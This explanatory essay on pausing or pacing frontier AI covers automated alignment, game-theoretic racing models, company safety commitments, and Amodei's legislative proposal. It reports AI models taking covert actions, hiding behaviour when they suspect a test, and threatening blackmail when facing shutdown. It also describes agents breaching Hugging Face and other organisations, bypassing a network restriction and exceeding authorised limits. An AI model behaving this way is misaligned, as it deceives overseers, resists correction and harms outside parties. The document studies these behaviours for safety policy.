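Many researchers plan to have a trusted AI help align its successor, which would then help align the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this could fail. The AI might sabotage the research. The AI and its human colleagues might find no solution, in which case people would at least know they had failed. Or the research might look convincing but contain errors that neither humans nor AI notice, so people train the next system wrongly believing it is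 safe. This third failure could happen even if the AI was honestly trying to help.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can do well on a safety test because it is safe or because it recognises that it is being tested. This problem complicates the best-known attempt to train models not to scheme, which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published in September 2025. A scheming model hides that it is pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, the researchers looked for "covert actions" because scheming is hard to observe directly. In a covert action, a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers found such behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

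They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read written rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. Both were commercial models that had already had a lot of alignment training, as Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn pointed out in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* In situations unlike those used in training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

That is a large improvement, but the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed this than when they didn't. So the training may have made the models more honest, better at detecting when their honesty was being tested, or both. The ambiguity would be worse with a much stronger model, which would probably be better at telling a test from real work.

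Interpretability is one way to tell the two explanations apart. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a technique that finds, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to use that word later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active at any moment, including words the model never writes.

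The researchers tested whether these patterns affect the model's answers by altering them. They asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" became active, although the word was not in the question, and Claude answered eight. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered six.

They then looked at a staged scenario in which Claude, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, but patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns linked to suspecting a test, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes threatened blackmail, so its good behaviour had depended at least partly on recognising the set-up.

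In another experiment, the researchers told Claude not to think about something, and the concept became active anyway, though less than when they asked Claude to think about it. This is reassuring because today's models seem to be bad at hiding their thoughts. A more capable model might be better at it, and then finding no worrying thoughts would be weak evidence that there were none. The technique also misses any idea that does not correspond to a single token, which is a word or piece of a word. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has independently replicated some of the findings on another model, but nobody can yet check whether they hold for superintelligence.

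These experiments support Amodei's claim that current models are worth studying. Researchers did not learn that a model could pass a blackmail test by recognizing it as a test until they had a model capable of doing so. With more time before anyone builds a successor, they could rerun their tests with that awareness switched off and find out which safety training still works.

### When a delay is worth most

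The case for delaying close to dangerous capability is that the models available for study then resemble the dangerous ones. The danger of leaving it late is that the most capable existing model may already be unsafe to keep running. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economist's model of the problem, weighs the two:

value of an extra month = (safety knowledge gained × danger still ahead) − danger of waiting.

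Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, it ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. Gan assumes that this pace carries a 75% chance of permanent loss of control, which is not the same as extinction, and that three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months.

At the start of the scenario, an extra month helps a lot, because waiting is nearly safe and almost all the danger is still ahead. The benefit then shrinks, and from about month 16 pausing makes a catastrophe more likely, because a dangerous model stays in use while little danger is left for new knowledge to prevent.

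That seems to favour pausing as early as possible. But safety research may become more productive as models improve, and lessons from weaker models may stop applying to stronger ones. Gan tests both possibilities for a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its capability research computing to safety work:

| Productivity of safety research | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk with that pause |
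|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | All | 0 | 15% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15% |
| Stays the same | Half | 2 | 31% |
| Triples | Half | 9 | 27% |

Waiting to start the pause lowers the risk noticeably only in the last row, from 30% with an immediate start to 27%. Starting too late could raise it by much more, because the danger rises steeply near the end. Real developers will not know which month they are in, which is a good reason to err on the early side.

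As of December 2026, month 0 in Gan's scenario has not arrived, because people still direct AI research and the best models cannot yet do a whole job reliably. Month 0 is well after 2023, so his results are compatible with Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have come too soon. Together they suggest delaying once models resemble the dangerous ones in the ways researchers need to study, but before the models being studied are dangerous to keep in use.

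Gan's model is more useful for comparing dates than for estimating how much a delay would help. He took the 75% from the AI Futures Project, along with its judgement that strict safety requirements would lower the risk to about 40%. He treated those requirements as a 12-month pause with an ordinary amount of safety research, then set the productivity of that research so that the model gives 40%. Nobody has measured how productive it would actually be. If it were half as productive as he assumed, the same formula would leave a risk of about 57%. If it achieved nothing, the pause would raise the risk slightly, to about 76%.

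The benefit of further delay also shrinks once researchers have solved the easier problems. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes there in a personal capacity, expects the first few years to be the most valuable. He weighs their benefit against the harm of waiting, supposing that safe superintelligence would end ordinary deaths and other threats to civilisation. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at 0.1%. On those figures, delay is worthwhile as long as each year reduces the risk from misaligned AI by at least a minimum amount, which falls between 0.1 and 1 percentage points depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks that is easy to achieve for years, though maybe not for decades.

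The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only people alive today and so favors a shorter delay. According to Carlsmith, Bostrom generally supports waiting a few years at most, even if the initial risk is as high as 99%, because the value of waiting depends on how quickly the risk falls.

### Frontier models and stored hardware

A common objection to a halt is that it would deprive safety researchers of the highly capable models in which some problems first appear. If development had stopped with the earlier Claude models, for example, researchers would have learned from the blackmail test that a model sometimes threatened blackmail, but not that a later one could hide the same tendency by recognising the test.

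However, researchers could still study existing models during a halt on training stronger ones. They have much left to learn from those models, and much of the work doesn't require the strongest model available. Chen and colleagues' agents developed their methods on small models, and the methods still worked on larger ones. The objection is stronger against a halt of many years, because researchers might run out of useful things to learn from the models they have. It is also a reason to move in steps, with developers building a somewhat stronger model, studying it, and going on only when they understand it well enough. Carlsmith prefers this to a single long pause.

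Another objection is that a halt would create a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing power that developers could put into training as soon as the halt ended. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, accepts that delay gives more time for alignment work but warns that an overhang could increase the risk. If the computing power available to a developer doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it grows fourfold during a one-year halt. Algorithms might also improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If both trends continued, the first model after the halt could use about eleven times as much effective computing power as the last one before it, and researchers would have no chance to study the models in between.

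At worst, the overhang lets developers catch up to where they would have been without the halt, but in one jump instead of several steps. The halt is then worse than no halt only if losing those steps matters more than gaining a year of research. It might, if the most important failures show up only in the intermediate models.

The size of the jump also depends on what happens when the halt ends. Gan shows that a developer could use the extra hardware for safety. In his scenario, a developer normally uses half its computing power for capability research. After waiting a year, it could follow the same path as before with one eighth of its computing power and put the rest into safety research. If it also devoted the year of waiting to safety, the risk would fall from 75% to 8%, even if safety research were only about 70% as productive as he normally assumes.

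The sacrifice would be enormous, because customers would get no computing power for 30 months. Competing companies would be unlikely to do this voluntarily, so the reply to the overhang objection depends on a rule that continues to limit developers after the halt. If an agreement collapsed suddenly, developers could use the stored hardware without that limit.

### Whether AI researchers make delay less necessary

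If AI does more of the safety research, developers may need less extra time. In Gan's formula, doubling the productivity of safety research would cut the risk from 75% to 40% in about six months instead of twelve. But a full year would cut it to about 17%, so the second six months would also become more valuable. Faster research therefore strengthens the case for a short delay and weakens the case for a very long one.

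This calculation assumes that only safety research speeds up. But AI is also accelerating capability research, so without a delay the dangerous models arrive sooner. Some safety work will not keep pace, because people still need to understand the results, and tests of how a model behaves over several days take several days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability. Carlsmith, who is generally enthusiastic about automated alignment research, argues that even if AI systems do nearly all the work, the amount of time they have still matters.

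Yudkowsky and Soares would not have AIs do alignment research. They think people should use the extra time to make humans more intelligent, and leave alignment to those smarter humans. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade, because they depend on slow biological research and on a small number of enhanced people. So how long a delay someone wants, two years or twenty, depends partly on whether they would trust AIs to do alignment research.

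That trust requires some way of checking the research. Chen and colleagues could use benchmarks because they had chosen failures that already had good ones. No such benchmark exists for the undetected errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues. A delay that produced ten times as much AI-written research would help only if people could tell which of it was right.

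## Company promises and one-company pauses

The simplest way to delay AI development and give alignment research more time is for each developer to restrain itself. It can promise in advance to stop at some danger point, or it can stop when something goes wrong. Neither requires a treaty, a law or consent from rivals, and AI companies tried both between 2023 and 2026.

### The Seoul commitments

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records voluntary promises that leading AI companies made in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to them at first and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which the risk from a model would be "intolerable". They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could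 not keep the risk below the thresholds, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Taken literally, that is a promise to stop. How much the promise reduces extinction risk depends on where a company sets its threshold, whether it notices when a model crosses that threshold, and whether it then stops.

Publication is the easiest part to check. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that had not, including Mistral in France and 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu in China. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

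The published frameworks are also weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because those industries had decades to develop their standards. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

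Stelling and colleagues judged companies' documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. Elon Musk's company xAI appears to have behaved worse. Model Republic's newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

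Some frameworks also let a company relax its safeguards in response to its rivals. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes the reasoning that if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, one more such model adds little danger. Suppose the first model creates a 10% chance of catastrophe and the second raises it to 11%. The second company can say it added only one percentage point. If the first company later updates its model, it can make the same argument by pointing to the second company's model, and neither has a reason to reduce the 11% risk.

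California has made these promises partly enforceable. Under a state law, SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. But developers write their own frameworks, so the law may also encourage them to promise less.

### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards ready. If they were not ready, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

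Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. The promise had never been fully unconditional, though many people had understood it that way. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

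Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials with human participants could provide more evidence, but took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. The second was that governments had done little about AI safety. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. For instance, the research organisation RAND judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

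These reasons rested on an argument about competition. Anthropic believed that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

The timing suggests that this incentive was becoming a practical problem. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was the next threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with 2018–2024. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic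 had roughly doubled, which puts the company near the new threshold, although METR used a later baseline. If Anthropic reaches the threshold, it must pursue goals from its own safety roadmap but does not have to pause.

The new policy has advantages too. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. Their main reservation is that Anthropic mostly grades its own work. The August report illustrates the problem, since METR later criticized it for understating the acceleration of AI research.

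People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise the policy, though he accepted that people could easily get a different impression. One critic commenting on LessWrong recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had said the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. The critics have a good point, because if a company can change a promise whenever it becomes hard to keep, the promise protects people only to the extent that changing it also harms the company. The harm to Anthropic seems to have been modest. The Future of Life Institute severely criticised the change in July, but still ranked Anthropic first among nine companies for safety, with a C+.

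### Did nine of twelve companies move their thresholds?

A caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* says that nine of "the 12 leading AI companies" set thresholds for caution, "only to move the goalposts as competitive pressures mounted". The caption cites no source and probably merges two separate findings.

The first half matches METR's count from December 2025. Twelve companies had published safety policies, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds. The twelve included smaller companies such as Magic and G42 but not DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer that had published no such policy, so they were not the twelve leading developers.

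The second half resembles the July 2026 index, whose reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) used the phrase "moving the goalposts" in reporting on the index. It also noted that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

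Stelling and colleagues provide independent evidence about two companies. Google DeepMind replaced some specific thresholds with vaguer ones and began to allow comparisons with competitors when deciding whether to release a model. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Together, the two studies document some weakening at five of the nine companies, but do not show any at the other four, Magic, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. Much of what the five companies weakened was their promises about what to do at a threshold, rather than the threshold itself.

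### Hugging Face and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of how well they could carry out cyberattacks. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A company's promise to stop at a danger point is of little use while the company does not know it has passed that point.

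METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test was scored.

OpenAI responded by pausing some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For two weeks it stopped the training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Meanwhile, xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, 9to5Mac reported. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after lifting the hold on its largest run.

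Anthropic had similar problems. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day. Its suspension and OpenAI's probably overlapped for part of August, although the two leading rivals had not agreed to pause. Both companies released a new flagship model within days of the end of August.

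OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a network restriction and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

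At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. The decision did not by itself stop OpenAI from training another model. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, though it restricted access at first.

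OpenAI later said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. The pause and the cancelled release did little visible harm to its competitive position. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, less than eight weeks after OpenAI announced the pause and between two and seven weeks after customers would have received GPT-6.1. It still scored within a few points of its rivals' November flagships. Outsiders cannot tell how much better OpenAI's model would have been without the pause.

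These episodes show that a leading developer can stop some of its work for weeks and stay near the front. Such pauses are useful because fixing a dangerous model before training a stronger one probably reduces the risk from both. But these pauses followed security failures by the companies' own models, which the companies had ordinary commercial and legal reasons to address. They are therefore weak evidence that a company would stop for a danger that has not yet appeared, or for a year of research, as in Gan's model of delay.

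### When racing pays

The competitive pressure on each company is easier to see in a simple game. Suppose that companies A and B compete for profits worth 100 in total, and that a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. Each can hold back or race. If both do the same, each expects half the profits. If only one races, it expects 75 and the other expects 25. Then

payoff = chance of avoiding catastrophe × expected profits.

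Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 4% if both hold back, 20% if one races and 36% if both race. All these numbers are invented. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 48, 48 | 20, 60 |
| A races | 60, 20 | 32, 32 |

If B holds back, A gets 60 by racing and 48 by holding back. If B races, A gets 32 by racing and 20 by holding back. The same is true for B, so each does better by racing, whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 32, although both would prefer the 48 they would get if both held back. A would race even if B's promise to hold back were completely reliable, because A would get 60 instead of 48. For both to hold back, something such as a penalty for racing has to change the payoffs.

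Now suppose that racing is more dangerous, with a 40% chance of catastrophe if one company races and 64% if both do.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 48, 48 | 15, 45 |
| A races | 45, 15 | 18, 18 |

A still does better by racing if B races, but if B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too. This is an assurance game. With these numbers, each company should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. A reliable way for the companies to check on each other could be enough to end this race, but it would not be enough in the prisoner's dilemma.

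In both tables, the assumed probability of a catastrophe is *r* if one company races and 1 − (1 − *r*)² if both do. With the profits given here, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is between about 2% and 36%, and an assurance game between 36% and 50%. Above 50%, each company does better by holding back even if its rival races.

What the companies believe about the danger therefore matters a great deal, because one confident company is enough to start a race. If B thinks *r* is 10%, it will race. A might think *r* is 40% and be willing to hold back if B did too, but if B races, A's best response is to race as well.

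The tables also count a catastrophe as no worse than bankruptcy, even though it would kill everyone. If a company in the first table counted catastrophe as a loss of 100 instead of zero, it would hold back whatever its rival did. Holding back would get it 44 rather than the 40 it would get by racing against a cautious rival, and 0 rather than −4 against a racing one. Whether the companies face a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends partly on how much their leaders care about outcomes that don't appear in the company's accounts.

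### More rivals and better information

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race in which each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety.

The model also includes enmity, a measure of how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to build safe AI as to build it itself. At 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If every team knows how capable the others are, the leading team chooses

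safety = lead over the second team / enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

If the leader were any more careful, the second team would cut its own safety to overtake it rather than lose. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to 40%. If the top two teams are level and feel any enmity, disaster is certain.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger can also grow as teams learn more about their own capabilities and one another's. If a team knows it is slightly behind, it can work out how much safety it needs to give up to win. Without that knowledge, it might be sacrificing safety for nothing.

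That result is worrying for AI in 2026, because the leading companies are close together and public benchmarks show roughly where each one stands. It also complicates the case for OpenAI's decision to publish a measure of its AI models' progress in support of shared standards, since more information about capabilities would tend to make the race in this model more dangerous. But the model leaves out agreements. If companies are in an assurance game, evidence about a rival's safeguards can help them hold back, and a shared measure of capability may help them agree on when those safeguards should apply.

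The model also assumes a single race with one winner. Real companies release AI systems every few months and can respond to what their rivals did last time. Repetition can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that races in one round can expect others to race in the next. This works less well when one side thinks it is close to a decisive lead, because the others may not get another round in which to respond.

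### Which game the companies are playing

Martin writes that OpenAI and Anthropic see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. The situation he describes is closer to an assurance game, because a company in a true prisoner's dilemma would race even with that assurance.

The companies' statements also fit an assurance game. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing if others did the same. Anthropic's new policy makes its stronger safeguards conditional on rivals adopting them too or on Anthropic having a clear lead. OpenAI complains of making "consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Other labs' standards would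 matter less to OpenAI if it intended to race regardless.

Companies lose little by making these statements, though. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also urge everyone to slow down, because it would gain if its rivals listened. Continuing to race doesn't show which game a company is in either, since racing is the best response to a racing rival in both tables. The pauses are better evidence because the companies gave something up, but the pauses were short and the companies had other reasons for them. Anthropic's later decision to delay a model from November to January is harder to explain as a response to an accident.

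Financial pressure pushes the other way. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the week their leaders called for a slowdown. However, Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing as a company that gave in to such pressure, hiding the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

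On balance, the evidence from 2026 looks more like an assurance game between Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is less clear that their rivals are playing the same game. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry did not need to slow down. If Meta or xAI sees much less danger in racing than Anthropic does, assurances between Anthropic and OpenAI will not be enough, because both would still face a competitor that prefers to race.

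## Anthropic's pacing plan

Unlike a promise between Anthropic and OpenAI, a law can restrain a competitor that prefers to race. Dario Amodei asked for such a law in November 2026. Over the preceding months, a request for pacing by company employees had grown into a list of proposed rules for Congress to pass.

### From a request to a plan

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or even pause AI development. Scientific American reported that the company gave few details beyond citing the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine.

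The following month, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which later reached 1,386 signatures. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not specify when anyone should slow down.

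That wording allowed people with different views to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was locked in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the statement for creating common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, and wanted companies to start designing mechanisms before the government got involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic stressed the liberties of the free world, which is an argument for American leadership as much as for caution. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed.

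In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi called the employee letter the most important open letter in years and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. Signing required little sacrifice, but in an assurance game it helps if researchers at every company know that their counterparts elsewhere are worried too.

Amodei turned the request into a plan on 12 September. He gave two reasons for acting then. AI had begun to speed up its own development since roughly the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

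1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, recalls that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed with Amodei within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers train on, did not.

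The endorsements did not visibly slow anyone down. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan Freedom Bunker article hostile to the plan, reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and that OpenAI unveiled a new model minutes later. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Pacing is hard to observe from outside because nobody can see how quickly a company would have moved otherwise.

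### The antitrust obstacle

The agreement between companies in Amodei's second step might be illegal in the United States. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and if AI companies agreed to delay better models, customers would lose a better product. A safety motive might not make the agreement legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned competitive bidding among its members, and rejected the society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

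Companies run less legal risk when they agree on testing methods than when they agree on release dates or capability limits, but dates and limits do more to slow a race. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He suggested that governments could facilitate the discussions and grant limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, told AI companies to police themselves without a cartel.

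A law largely avoids this problem, because companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement. The law also binds companies that would never have joined an agreement. Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, relies much more on legislation. He argues that voluntary commitments are not enough, since a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public. He wants AI safety rules to be compulsory, as safety rules are in aviation and medicine.

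### What the law would require

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes five principles Amodei proposes for a law that would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Companies would have to assess risks before training or using a model, submit to outside tests, admit embedded evaluators, wait before using a much stronger model to build its successor, and stop if capability got too far ahead of safety.

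The risk assessments would cover alignment, monitoring and security. A company would have to carry one out when it started training a new frontier model, when it started using the model internally, and before release. It would also have to report serious incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

Zvi likes these assessments but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic would find hard to game. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 that is separate from its own scaling policy, and he takes this as proof that the company will file one document for the law and keep another "for real". The inference is harsh, since a company may have good reasons to separate its legal duties from its wider aims. But the separate framework suggests that a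 legal requirement to assess risk may produce only the minimum assessment.

Under the testing principle, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could then block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable, but deciding which risks are unacceptable is difficult. Freedom Bunker reports that in late July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. Regulators might reasonably disagree about whether to stop a model over such a result or ask for better monitoring.

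In October, Anthropic had circulated a much narrower proposal among lawmakers in the form of a draft bill. The government could block a model only if there was an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. An evaluator who found such a threat would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. No other agency could order a stop. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds that the bill would have overridden some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

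The word "imminent" is a bigger weakness in that test than the threshold of 50 deaths, which anything that threatened human extinction would easily exceed. A model that might escape human control two generations later poses no imminent threat today, and the evidence that it is dangerous will probably be ambiguous.

In November, Amodei asked for considerably more. He wants regulators to be able to stop training as well as release, and wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an AI law organisation, responded that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever its essays say. The essay and the bill may both be sincere, with the bill reflecting what Anthropic thought Congress would pass. If so, legislators will learn more about the company's position from the next draft bill than from another essay.

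Amodei's final principle would let authorities block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. A qualified agency such as CAISSI, a US government body, would set the thresholds, and his essay doesn't specify them. He had described similar checkpoints in September, where a developer would have to provide evidence of specific safety properties before continuing.

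This closely resembles the promise that Anthropic made in 2023 and withdrew in February 2026. One reason for withdrawing it was the fear of falling behind rivals, which a law binding all American developers would mostly remove. Another was that tests were inconclusive. The law would not improve the tests, but it could specify who bears the burden of proof. An unclear result would stop the training run if the developer has to show that a model is below the threshold, but not if the agency has to show that the model is above it.

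### A speed limit on self-improvement

The plan's most original part is a waiting period. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a company could not use it to advance later frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. His concern is full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks today's AI cannot do but may be able to soon.

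During the wait, the company continues its research with its previous model, so it loses only the difference in speed between the old model and the new one. Suppose each new model takes as much research as people could do in 360 days without AI. Model A, which the company already uses, makes research twice as fast. Model B makes it three times as fast, C four times and D six times. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores training time.

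| Event | Day, with no wait | Day, with a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Company finishes B | 180 | 180 |
| B starts helping to build C | 180 | 240 |
| Company finishes C | 300 | 320 |
| C starts helping to build D | 300 | 380 |
| Company finishes D | 390 | 425 |
| D starts helping to build E | 390 | 485 |
| Company finishes E | 450 | 505 |

Three waits of 60 days delay model E by only 55 days. As long as the next model takes longer to build than the wait lasts, each wait adds

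extra days = length of wait × (1 − speed with old model / speed with new model).

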